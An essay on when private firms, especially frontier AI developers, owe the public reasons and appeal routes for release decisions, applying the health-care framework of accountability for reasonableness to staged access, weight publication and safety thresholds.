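# Public justification and appeal standards for safety-critical release decisions by private firms

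## What a release decision is and what makes one legitimate

A release decision is a firm's choice to make a product available, restrict it, delay it or withdraw it, including who gets access. Most products mainly affect the buyer, but some can also harm people who never bought them. A car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians, and an artificial intelligence (AI) model that helps a customer write malicious software endangers whoever that customer attacks. Nobody elected the firm, and the people at risk usually have no contract with it. Public justification means giving those people reasons for the decision that they can examine. An appeal standard sets out who may challenge the decision, on what grounds, and what happens if the challenge succeeds.

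Health care faced a similar problem before AI developers did. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health organisations decided which treatments to refuse, and asked when patients should accept a refusal. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions for a fair process. Applying those conditions to product releases takes some care, partly because releases come in several forms.

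### The forms a release can take

General sale, the familiar form of release, makes a product available to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms. AI developers usually sell a model this way through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Either way, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and the customer receives only its outputs.

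Under staged or restricted access, the developer gives some people access before others or gives them different kinds of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) calls each way of using a model an "access style" and the full set of styles a company grants an "access regime". A company might give the model itself to a government safety institute, let trusted researchers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and offer the public a chat window. Kembery and Reed propose that companies record these choices in a grid, with user groups as rows, access styles as columns, and in each cell a judgement of how far the evidence supports access. The same model can pose quite different dangers in different cells. A user with fine-tuning access may be able to train the safeguards away, whereas a chat user has to find a jailbreak,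 a prompt that gets around them.

Publishing a model's weights goes further. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, modify it and pass it on. The remaining forms are delaying a product that a firm could release and withdrawing a product or type of access that it already offers.

Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. A firm can end a delay with one announcement, but the lost time does harm. Kembery and Reed count slower safety research and forgone uses among the downsides of excessive restriction. A developer can also roll back access to a model it runs on its own computers by closing accounts, narrowing the eligible group or switching the model off. This doesn't remove the outputs users already have, and it can hurt customers who built their work on the model.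 A carmaker that recalls a car has less control, because it depends on owners to bring the car in.

A company cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. It can take down its own copy, but copies elsewhere keep working. Kembery and Reed therefore advise particular caution about dangerous capabilities when a company considers making weights downloadable. Where the evidence is unclear, they suggest a sustained period of testing behind a closely monitored API, after which the company can still decide whether to publish the weights.

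In 2024, researchers found little procedure behind AI companies' release decisions. OpenAI planned to restrict dangerous models to trusted parties but had published no criteria for deciding whom to trust. Meta's chief executive had said the company would stop open-sourcing its models if their capabilities changed in a way that made openness irresponsible, but Meta had not published how it would judge that. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept to such intentions.

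### The documents that AI companies publish

The debate about AI releases centres on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability that exists. Their developers publish several kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test shows one; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had one by 2024. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report is a company's argument about how much danger its models pose, and often covers several models at once.

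A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so an argument that a model is safe to offer through a chat window does not establish that its weights are safe to publish. Kembery and Reed propose that companies commit in advance to grant an access style only if there is a clear safety case for it.

A system card can report every test accurately without explaining why the company thought the results were good enough for release. Companies that publish this reasoning tend to put it in the risk report or the safety case. Finding a flaw in any of these documents does not in itself give a reader a way to have the decision reconsidered.

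### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

*From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) distinguishes a right decision, which is the morally correct one in the situation, from a legitimate one, which somebody whose authority we should accept has made in an appropriate way. In its example of an acquittal, a jury clears a guilty defendant after a fair trial. The verdict is wrong, but people have good reason to accept it because a court with the authority to decide reached it properly. By contrast, an unelected dictator who donates food during a famine does the right thing without any legitimate authority.

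The same distinction between rightness and legitimacy applies to product releases. A company that releases an untested model on a hunch and happens to harm nobody has made a correct decision by luck. Another company might test against published criteria, explain its reasoning, answer objections, and then release a model that does damage nobody foresaw. Its decision was wrong but may still have been legitimate. A company can't secure legitimacy just by going through the steps, though, because, as Nyrup points out, rightness and legitimacy affect each other. A procedure that keeps producing abhorrent outcomes gives people reason to doubt its legitimacy, and visible care in reaching a decision gives them some reason to think it right. A series of harmful releases would therefore count against a firm's process even if its paperwork were thorough.

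Legitimacy in this sense is a moral standing. The word is also used empirically, for whether people in fact accept a decision-maker's authority. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, call this empirical or de facto legitimacy. They suggest that officials may convene citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens deliberate on policy, partly to gain this acceptance at a time of declining political trust. Good publicity can win acceptance for a badly made decision, and a public that distrusts a whole industry may reject a well-made one. Accountability for reasonableness concerns moral standing. Nyrup explains that if a decision meets its conditions, the people affected ought to find the decision acceptable, whether or not they do.

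Studies that ask decision-makers about their own fairness need careful reading. Reeleder, Martin and colleagues (2005), in *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say...*, surveyed the chief executives of all 160 Ontario hospitals, or their delegates, and received 86 replies. Of those who answered the question, 60.7% rated their own hospital's priority setting as fair. Respondents were more critical of enforcement, with 39.5% saying their hospital met that condition well, compared with 75.0% for relevance. The team did not check the answers against interviews with staff or the community, so the figures show only what the people in charge believed. A company's assurance that its release process was fair is the same kind of evidence.

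### Where the four conditions come from

American insurers in the 1990s limited care directly, by refusing to cover new technologies, and indirectly, by paying doctors in ways that rewarded them for providing less. Clinicians, patients and the public often believed that the "bottom line" alone drove these decisions, according to *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000). Appeals to principle did little to restore trust, because people disagree about how much priority to give the worst off and how to add up small benefits across many patients. Several countries had set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but the principles were too general to decide cases. Daniels concluded that people who cannot agree on principles may still be able to agree on a fair process.

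He and Sabin had set out that argument in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), whose subtitle includes "the legitimacy problem for insurers". They developed it in 1998 in articles on managed care, the American arrangement in which a health plan controls the money and, to a large extent, the choice of treatment. *Moving Towards Accountability for Reasonableness* (Wagner, Samaha and colleagues, 2019) notes that the relevance condition was originally called "reasonableness", and that the condition now often called revisability was originally called "appeals".

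The research behind the framework covered both public and private health systems, although the framework is usually described as one for private insurers. In a blog post, *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania* (2007), Sabin recalled that the research began in the early 1990s, with field studies in not-for-profit health maintenance organisations, Medicaid programmes (public insurance for people with low incomes) and the federal health service for military veterans. Each had a total budget for the care of a defined population. Sabin added that a backlash against managed care had since left the United States with fewer budgeted systems, and that the framework was used much more abroad, in countries such as Canada, England, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, did name one large private adopter, the non-profit health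 plan Kaiser Permanente. Practical experience with the conditions thus comes mostly from bodies that already answer to the public, and much less from commercial firms competing to reach the market first.

Reeleder and colleagues give a compact wording of the four conditions for health care. Each has a counterpart for a product release.

| Condition | Wording for health care | Restated for a product release |
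|---|---|---|
| Publicity | "Limit-setting decisions and their rationales must be publicly accessible." | The public can see the firm's decision, including who gets which kind of access, and the reasons for it. |
| Relevance | Decisions must have a basis in "evidence, reasons, and principles that fair-minded parties can agree are relevant" to meeting a covered population's diverse needs within limited resources. | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, including those who bear the risk without buying the product, can agree bear on whether, how and to whom the firm releases it. |
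| Revision and appeals | There is "a mechanism for challenge and dispute resolution", with an opportunity to revise decisions in the light of further evidence or arguments. | People can challenge the decision, and the firm can narrow, widen or withdraw access in the light of new evidence or argument. |
| Enforcement | There is "either a voluntary or public regulation of the process" to secure the first three conditions. | Something, voluntary or legal, ensures that the firm meets the other three conditions. |

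The publicity condition covers the grounds of a decision as well as its outcome. Daniels wrote that there must be "no secrets where justice is involved", since people cannot fairly be expected to accept a decision about their well-being without knowing its basis. Sabin's 2007 version adds that organisations should communicate their reasons without waiting to be asked. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*, a 2022 case study of the Israeli committee that advises on which treatments to fund, criticises the committee for releasing its transcripts late, since publicity is worthwhile only while the topic is still current. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration broadcast its deliberations on COVID-19 vaccines live. An AI company that publishes its reasoning months after releasing a model's weights has a worse version of the Israeli committee's problem.

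In the relevance condition, "fair-minded" people are those who look for terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another. They must agree on which considerations belong in the decision, but they may weigh them differently. In the original setting, a shared goal determined which considerations belonged. The insurer had to explain how it sought "value for money" in meeting its members' health needs. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism?* (Badano, 2017) quotes that phrase and criticises it as too permissive. A product release has no common budget to spend well. The nearest equivalent is probably the goal of spreading a product's benefits without exposing other people to dangers they have no good reason to accept, and reasonable people will disagree about which dangers those are.

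The four conditions require neither a public vote nor rules written in advance. Hutton Ferris and Kniess stress that participation by the public or stakeholders is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy under the framework. It helps only so far as it brings more relevant reasons into the discussion or makes the process easier to see. Daniels expressly did not require health systems to spell out their rationing principles ahead of time, because he expected them to learn from real cases. Kembery and Reed, by contrast, want AI companies to commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or revoke access. Irreversible forms of release are a good argument for this stricter demand. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment can at least cover it for the next patient, while a company that wrongly publishes a model's weights has lost its chance to learn before the harm spreads.

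### Members and outsiders

The 2009 debate article *In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early on Account of Their Opportunity Costs?* describes the typical case for which Daniels and Sabin built the framework. A board must choose between paying one member's enormous bills for a rare and terrible disease and providing dental care for everyone in the plan. A patient who is refused belongs to the pool, and the money the board saves goes to other members' care. The refusal is still painful, but the board can justify it to the patient by referring to a scheme in which the patient also has a share.

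The firm's revenue gives its shareholders a reason to accept a release, but an outsider whom the release endangers may have no share in that revenue. To satisfy the relevance condition, the firm has to offer reasons that also count from the outsider's position, such as wide benefits to the public or evidence that the product adds little to existing dangers.

Buyers who know a product's risks accept some of them by buying it, but their consent is not enough to make a release legitimate. Nyrup argues that informed consent can settle a trade-off within one patient's own values, but not one that affects a whole population. If enough people share their personal data, for example, machine learning systems can infer highly personal facts about those who refused. Requiring everyone's agreement would let a single objector deprive everyone else of a large social good, while simple majority rule can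 override groups with sound reasons for caution. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists initially opposed reporting infections by name, since a privacy breach exposed them to discrimination that other patients were less likely to face.

A patient knows about a refusal, knows who made it and has an obvious motive to appeal, whereas someone injured by a released product may learn of the danger only afterwards and may never trace the injury to its source. An appeal process that relies on injured people to complain would therefore miss many of those who most need it. Nyrup expects the framework to need modification outside health rationing and describes two further conditions that public health ethicists have proposed. Inclusiveness requires input from everyone a decision affects, and empowerment requires active steps to counter gaps in knowledge and power. Both seem more pressing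 for outsiders than for members of a health plan.

Restricted access is the form of release most like the original problem. A researcher turned away by a company has lost a benefit, knows it, and can ask the company to reconsider, much like a patient whose insurer has refused a treatment. The conditions need little adjustment for restricted access and the most for general sale and published weights, where the people with the strongest grounds for complaint may have no dealings with the firm.

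Fair process also has a limited role in decisions that depend on evidence. The debate article on clinical trials argues against a proposal to use the framework for deciding when to stop a trial early, because stopping rules depend on degrees of scientific certainty. A release decision involves questions of both fact and value. Whether a model would materially help an attacker is a question of fact, and agreement among fair-minded people cannot make a poor test of it informative. The case for a fair process is strongest on the value question of how much added danger strangers should bear for the sake of the model's benefits.

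## Whether private firms owe the public reasons

A firm whose release puts strangers in danger does not necessarily owe them an explanation. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without publishing their reasons for driving, and most companies launch products with no public justification beyond advertising. Anyone who thinks an AI developer owes more has to explain how its release decisions differ from these cases.

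### The case for a duty

One reason to think private firms owe the public an explanation is that their releases can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and customers cannot consent for them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes this point about digital services and adds that consent counts only where a person has a reasonable alternative. Giving up the digital world is too great a sacrifice to be a reasonable alternative. Non-customers endangered by an AI release have even less choice, because they cannot opt out by closing an account.

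Outsiders who have not consented have grounds to complain about harm, but this alone does not show that a firm owes them reasons, because it could be careful and say nothing. Lazar bases his argument for giving reasons on power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He holds that the purpose of such power, how it is used, and who holds it must all be justified. Good results can settle only whether the purpose is justified.

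Publicity matters both to how power is used and to who holds it. Power used properly stays within limits, follows rules that people know in advance, and leaves its holder open to challenge and replacement, but nobody can challenge a breach they cannot detect. Lazar argues that the right to govern people comes from their authorisation, which works much like consent. Authorisation counts for little if people do not know what they are authorising, and they cannot withdraw it if they do not know it exists. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret computer selection and keeps no record. A constable who orders you to pick up litter may really have been appointed, but neither you nor any bystander can know, so the town has failed to give its constables authority. Lazar concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those who govern do so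 legitimately and with proper authority.

He thinks the powerful owe this duty mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the individuals a decision affects, so it applies even when the people a release injures never trace the injury to its source. Where each decision matters little on its own, the organisation may not need to explain every one separately, and an account of how it makes decisions of that kind can be enough.

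Lazar writes mainly about governments and online platforms. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), counts the developers of frontier models among the private firms that hold "de facto public authority". These developers write the rules and guardrails that shape what people around the world can say and do with a model, but no political community appointed them. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the empirical sense, so a lack of it predicts resistance and political conflict but does not by itself prove that a firm has done wrong.

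In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes a private design choice that worked like public policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps could run successfully on most phones only by using a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which could not supplement manual contact tracing by health officials. Lazar leaves open whether they weighed privacy against public health correctly. He objects that they made a choice for everybody that belonged to the health authorities of democracies.

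Lazar's argument only partly fits release decisions. His strict requirement applies to governing power, which is the power to settle and enforce the norms by which an institution works. A company that decides what its model will refuse to do governs its users in that sense. If the model helps a criminal, the company has set no rules for the victim, but it has exposed the victim to a risk. Lazar counts exposure to risk when he measures how much power one party has over another, and he thinks the demands of legitimacy rise with the stakes. His argument therefore supports a duty to give the public reasons that is slight for most products and approaches what governments owe when a private choice could badly harm a great many people.

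### The case against a duty

Opponents of the duty can point out that firms already answer to owners who can replace managers, customers who can leave, courts that can award damages and regulators that can impose fines. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that helps to explain why this list satisfies some people and not others. Agent accountability is owed by someone who performs a task to whoever delegated it. Forensic accountability applies to anyone who causes harm, under general moral and legal standards, with or without a contract. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders have agent accountability in mind and its critics have forensic accountability in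 mind, so they don't address each other's arguments. Similarly, an AI company can keep its board fully informed about a release while telling the public nothing, and answering to its owners does not settle what it owes outsiders.

Customers can hold a firm accountable by taking their business elsewhere. In their work on managed care, Daniels and Sabin called this market accountability and contrasted it with accountability for reasonableness. A health plan meets the market standard if it tells buyers what options it offers and how well it has performed, so that they can switch plans if they are dissatisfied. It does not have to justify any particular refusal of coverage. Under accountability for reasonableness, the plan must also give its reasons for setting limits and let people dispute them.

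Market accountability is weak protection even for patients, since someone who falls seriously ill cannot easily switch insurers. People who are not customers cannot respond by switching to another company. Some customers will care about them, and a large corporate buyer may avoid a developer with a reckless reputation. But other customers will prefer the riskier product, because a model that refuses fewer requests is more useful to many honest users as well as to criminals.

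Courts and regulators protect outsiders. A pedestrian can sue the maker of a defective car without being its customer, and a medicines regulator can refuse a drug and publish its reasons. Where a competent public body has examined the evidence and made the decision, the firm's own justification adds little. A lawsuit is a weaker substitute because it comes after the damage, requires a traceable cause, and helps only if the defendant can pay.

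A more principled objection is that only governments owe the public reasons. States can tax and imprison people, who usually cannot escape them, and they act in their citizens' name. A software company does none of this, and its freedom to do business would mean little if it had to defend every product in public. Lazar agrees that the standards apply most strictly to states, but he says this is because state power has high stakes and because states govern, so a private firm that has similar effects falls under similar standards. He adds that law often leaves new technology ungoverned, and that if companies do not fill the gap responsibly, nobody else is likely to do so soon.

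Governments also have interests of their own. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a 2026 article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, cites Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok over alleged policy failures such as the spread of false information. It also cites the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which some observers saw as political retaliation. The article is just as critical of companies. It reports that on 25 February 2026 Anthropic almost entirely removed from its safety framework the commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Publishing the commitment did not bind the company to it, but did allow outsiders to see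 the change.

Another defence of private discretion is that developers know more about their models. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), a developer may notice a jump in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that no business using the model could observe in time. The paper concludes that strong developer authority over releases is often necessary, while customers should keep authority over what the model does in their own operations. Superior knowledge is a good reason to let a developer stop a release, but a weaker reason to let it go ahead without explanation, because the developer may also gain most from accepting the danger. Lazar denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to exercise power. Outsiders also need the developer's explanation more when they can't observe the danger themselves.

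That account has to meet some standard, and the sceptics have a point here. Lechterman argues that accountability can verify compliance with settled standards but cannot determine what the standards should be. Nobody has settled, for example, how much a chatbot may add to the danger of a biological attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. In *Setting limits fairly* (2002), Daniels and Sabin take nearly the opposite view, and rely on fair process because principles are in dispute. Lechterman accepts that giving accounts can expose flagrant wrongdoing before people agree on norms, and can be a first step towards regulation.

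These objections narrow the duty to give reasons but do not defeat it. A firm owes the public little beyond ordinary honesty where outsiders face no serious danger, or where a public body has judged the danger and explained its judgement. The duty remains in other cases because the people and institutions that firms already answer to either have no stake in outsiders' safety or act too late to protect it.

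### Whether procedure can authorise private power

A firm may have no right to make a release decision even if it gives excellent reasons for it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes who is entitled to a power from how they exercise it. It discusses why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide someone's bail conditions. Joe would not gain that authority by conducting the hearing fairly.

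Abiri makes the same objection to corporate procedure. Social media platforms have written rules in legal language, trained professional decision-makers and offered appeals. This can make content moderation less arbitrary, but it does not explain why a company or its chief executive should hold so much power over public speech. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that even when corporations adopt fair procedures, their authority still does not come from the consent of the governed. In the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar directly asks AI companies on what basis they consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology.

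The objection is correct about authorisation, and it applies more strongly to AI developers than to the bodies Daniels and Sabin studied, which had been given charge of a shared budget, whereas nobody put AI companies in charge of strangers' safety. Parts of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, came out of private bargaining, but that alone hardly makes the law illegitimate, because elected representatives voted for it. A firm has no such vote behind it, so its legitimacy depends more on how open its process is.

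Fair procedure can still restrain a firm's power, even though it cannot authorise that power. When a firm publishes its reasons, critics can test them, the firm finds it harder to switch to a different rationale later, and legislators can use them when writing rules. Abiri accepts that corporate procedure curbs arbitrariness and that organisations learn from it to reason in public, and Lazar treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree. Abiri proposes bringing private rule-making under binding public law, with channels through which the people affected can shape the rules. Voluntary procedure is risky because a firm can cite its own good process as proof that no law is needed. A firm that defends its discretion as a stopgap should be willing to see legislation replace that discretion.

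### Two philosophical objections to the framework

Even if firms owe the public reasons, accountability for reasonableness may be the wrong template for giving them. Daniels claimed that its four conditions make decisions fair as well as legitimate, but the bioethicist Annette Rid (2009) finds in *Justice and procedure* that he never made clear how process and fairness connect.

Daniels built on the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In pure procedural justice, the procedure is the only standard, so any distribution of winnings from an honest roulette wheel is fair. In perfect procedural justice, people know independently what a just result would be and have a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if the person cutting a cake will get the smallest slice, they have every reason to cut it equally. In imperfect procedural justice, people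 know what a just result would be but have no infallible way to reach it. A criminal trial, for example, sometimes convicts an innocent person.

Rid tests these ideas on a case adapted from Daniels, in which a health provider must decide whether to pay for an expensive chemotherapy that gives about 60% of patients with no other options two more months of life. Rid proposes calling Daniels's framework "constrained pure procedural justice," in which principles of justice rule out some options and a fair process chooses among the rest. The framework differs from roulette because Daniels would not accept an outcome that violated equality of opportunity, even if the provider had followed the steps. It differs from the cake and the trial because the relevance condition does not single out one correct answer. Both a last chance for desperate patients and a better use of the money elsewhere are relevant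 reasons. Daniels's definitions of a relevant reason do not help, and one of them is circular, since it defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people accept and fair-minded people as those who look for relevant reasons.

On this reading, some product releases would be wrong whatever process the firm had followed. The reading also leaves gaps in the process. Rid notes that a provider could cover a chemotherapy treatment in the first half of the year and refuse the same treatment in the second while meeting every condition, so she calls for a consistency rule. She also asks for active communication, public involvement, a clear voting procedure and an impartiality condition that would exclude decision-makers whose interests prevent them from balancing competing claims. Impartiality is the hardest of these for a commercial firm to meet, because it earns revenue from releasing the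 product.

In *Just health: replies and further thoughts*, Daniels answered Rid and the other contributors to a symposium on his book, clarifying some of his positions and modifying others. In the book, he had conceded that the process would be "imperfect at best" for anyone who insists that a particular principle identifies the just outcome. He had also denied that public involvement is valuable in itself.

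Badano argues that accountability for reasonableness breaks with Rawls in a way that matters even to non-Rawlsians. Rawls objected to utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total satisfaction, because it treats a population as if it were one person. A person may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but in a society one individual suffers the loss and another enjoys the gain. Badano finds the same fault in cost-effectiveness analysis, which adds up health benefits across patients and seeks the largest total for the money. Accountability for reasonableness doesn't let that calculation decide everything, but it sets no firm limit on its influence. The same problem arises in product releases, where a company can nearly always find small conveniences for millions of users that add up to more than a grave injury to a few outsiders.

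Badano's other criticism is that the relevance condition admits many considerations but gives no rule for ranking them. Decision-makers have to settle conflicts by intuition, which can conceal the influence of vested interests. In 2005, British newspapers, patient groups and the Health Secretary pressed local health authorities to fund the drug Herceptin for early-stage breast cancer before the European regulator had received the evidence it needed to assess the drug's safety for that use. One authority reversed its refusal after the Health Secretary met its staff. Badano grants that publicity and appeals help, because no official would openly admit to funding a drug to please its manufacturer. But an official can still announce whichever ranking of the reasons suits the lobby. A firm has the same latitude if it can justify a release by saying only that the benefits outweighed the risks.

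Badano suggests replacing relevance with "full acceptability", under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. They would compare individuals' claims in pairs, without adding them up, and favour whoever has the strongest. For a release, they would compare the most endangered outsider's complaint with the strongest claim of any single beneficiary. The method is hard to apply to risks, because a person who faces a one-in-a-million chance of death has a weak complaint beforehand and an overwhelming one if the death occurs. Badano offers the idea only as a direction for further work. In replies to a symposium years before Badano's article, Daniels described his own requirement as an "attenuated" form of universal acceptability, in which everyone must be able to see that the reasons are relevant. Even under Daniels's weaker standard, a firm can make it harder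 for hidden interests to influence its decision by saying how it ranked its reasons, and by reporting the danger to the worst-placed outsider separately from the total benefit.

### Evidence from health care

These defects would matter less in practice if fair process reliably won acceptance, but researchers have rarely tested whether it does. Most empirical work uses the four conditions to grade how institutions make decisions. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* applied them to a Ugandan hospital, and *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* applied them to a surgical technology. *Priority setting for the implementation of artemisinin-based combination therapy policy in Tanzania* found that the national choice of a new antimalarial drug met none of the four. Such studies show whether decision-makers followed the framework,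 and the Ontario survey showed how hospital leaders rated themselves. Neither measures whether the people affected accept decisions more readily when an institution does well against the conditions.

Kieslich and Littlejohns (2015), in *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, knew of no study that had answered that question, and published a plan for one. They proposed to score a sample of England's clinical commissioning groups, which then bought health services locally, on eight values, including transparency, accountability, cost-effectiveness and fairness. They would then interview patient groups, clinicians and other interested parties to find out whether people were more likely to regard the decisions of high-scoring groups as legitimate. The researchers expected some exceptions, because political loyalties or entrenched local alliances could make people distrust a body that had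 met every condition.

The Israeli case study, *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*, comes closer to measuring acceptance. Yael Assor and Dan Greenberg analysed 119 public documents from 2010 to 2020: 110 media articles, six parliamentary debates and three Supreme Court rulings. Assor interviewed 70 people. Of the articles, 68 supported the legitimacy of the country's funding committee, four disputed it, and the rest took no explicit position. All the parliamentary and court documents supported it.

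The researchers also scored the committee at three dates on 15 items drawn from the four conditions. Their scores add up to a patchy record, despite the support.

| Condition | Items | 1999 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 4 | none met | 1 met, 1 partly | 2 met, 1 partly |
| Relevance | 4 | 2 met | 2 met, 1 partly | 2 met, 1 partly |
| Revision and appeals | 4 | none met | none met | 1 partly |
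| Enforcement | 3 | 1 partly | 2 partly | 2 partly |

By 2019 the committee fully met only four of the 15 items, and nobody could appeal against its final recommendations. Assor and Greenberg infer that publicity and relevance matter most for legitimacy, and some of their interviews support this. The committee opened its sessions to journalists after a decade of hostile coverage, and one journalist recalled that until then "we imagined the worst". Reporters then told their readers that the process was fairly boring.

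The study cannot show that openness caused the support, because it covers a single committee and has no public documents from before 2010 for comparison. It did not survey ordinary citizens, and 38 of the 70 interviewees were committee members or staff. The documents also praised the committee for professional expertise and freedom from political pressure, which an AI company judging its own product would struggle to claim. All four dissenting articles called for each health plan to make its own decisions. Better procedure would not have resolved this objection, which was about who held the power.

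A firm that adopts fair process mainly to win trust is relying on thin evidence that it does so. The moral case for fair process doesn't depend on winning trust, since a firm can owe people reasons that fail to persuade them.

### Which releases trigger the duty

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI should state publicly who can stop a system and who is accountable for allowing it. A hospital or factory that uses such a system in its own decisions would have to state the same. Requiring full public justification for every product would hide the important cases among trivial ones, so a firm needs a way to sort them. The arguments above suggest four questions for doing so.

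- **Severity.** Could the release plausibly contribute to death, serious injury or large-scale disruption? The firm should consider the worst credible outcome, and should count small effects that add up. Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate, where slightly influencing each voter can decide the result.
- **Effect on non-users.** Could the harm fall on people who neither bought the product nor chose to use it?
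- **Competent regulator.** Has a public body with the expertise to judge the release, access to the evidence and the power to refuse approved it and published its reasons?
- **Reversibility.** If the firm changed its mind, could it stop further harm?

A private firm owes the public reasons for a release decision when the harm could be severe and could reach non-users, and no competent regulator has taken responsibility for the decision. If the firm can withdraw the product effectively, it may publish its main reasons at release and expand them as evidence arrives. Otherwise, it owes the full reasons before release, and if it is unsure whether the harm could be severe, it should assume that it could.

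Medicine is a useful test of this rule. Lazar accepts that patients can sensibly choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain, but he replies that trials can measure a treatment's effects and that patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. By the same reasoning, a firm owes the public less explanation for a product whose effects it can measure safely and whose risks fall on the people it serves. But nobody can run a randomised trial of a rare catastrophe, and a developer's interests may diverge sharply from those of the people it endangers.

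| Question | Photo app update that moves a menu | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Could the harm be severe? | No | Yes, unless good evidence rules out serious help with attacks |
| Could it reach non-users? | No | Yes |
| Has a competent regulator approved it and given reasons? | Not needed | Depends on the country; voluntary testing without a power to refuse does not count |
| Can the firm reverse it? | Yes | Largely, if the model stays on its computers; no, if it publishes the weights |
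| Result | Ordinary release notes | Public reasons, in full beforehand if the firm publishes the weights |

The size of an update is a poor guide to its danger. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals, harming many people who had never heard of the company. A small change to an AI model can matter as much if it removes a safeguard or lets customers fine-tune the model for the first time. The firm should therefore ask the four questions again whenever a change adds capability, widens access or weakens protection. For routine changes, it can publish a single explanation of how it classifies them.

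The firm will usually decide for itself whether the duty applies, and it has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. Anyone can check that decision for a photo app by looking at the product, but judging severity for a frontier model depends on tests that outsiders have not seen. A developer that claims its frontier model falls outside the duty therefore has to publish its evidence.

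## Setting the criteria and the decision-maker in advance

A firm can easily satisfy the duty to give reasons if it can choose its standard after seeing the test results. By then it has spent the development budget, customers are waiting, and the people judging the evidence know which standards the product would pass. A manager can sincerely conclude that an alarming test was unrealistic or that a limit was too cautious, and outsiders cannot tell whether that conclusion is sound or merely convenient.

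*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in its draft safety framework of February 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. An outsider who sees only the documents cannot tell whether xAI dropped the thresholds because its model had crossed them.

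### What to fix before testing

A firm can set in advance the harm it is worried about, the level that triggers action, the action, the baseline for comparison, and who decides. It cannot usefully set every test in advance, because AI tests go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious.

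Criteria that measure how much risk a model adds depend on a baseline, which is easy to overlook. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes a threshold from OpenAI's framework that uses a fixed baseline. It asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind instead compares its models with what is "widely available", and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. When the baseline can move, one company's dangerous release loosens the standard for every other company that uses such a baseline, even if their written policies stay the same. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could penalise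 careful companies when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. A firm can meet both concerns by reporting the total risk alongside the risk its product adds. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small.

Fixing the standard in advance also shifts the temptation to how the firm reads the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy before 2026, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but wishes it had not been under that pressure (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A firm therefore needs to decide in advance who will judge the evidence, and to choose people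 who can bear the consequences of an unwelcome answer.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

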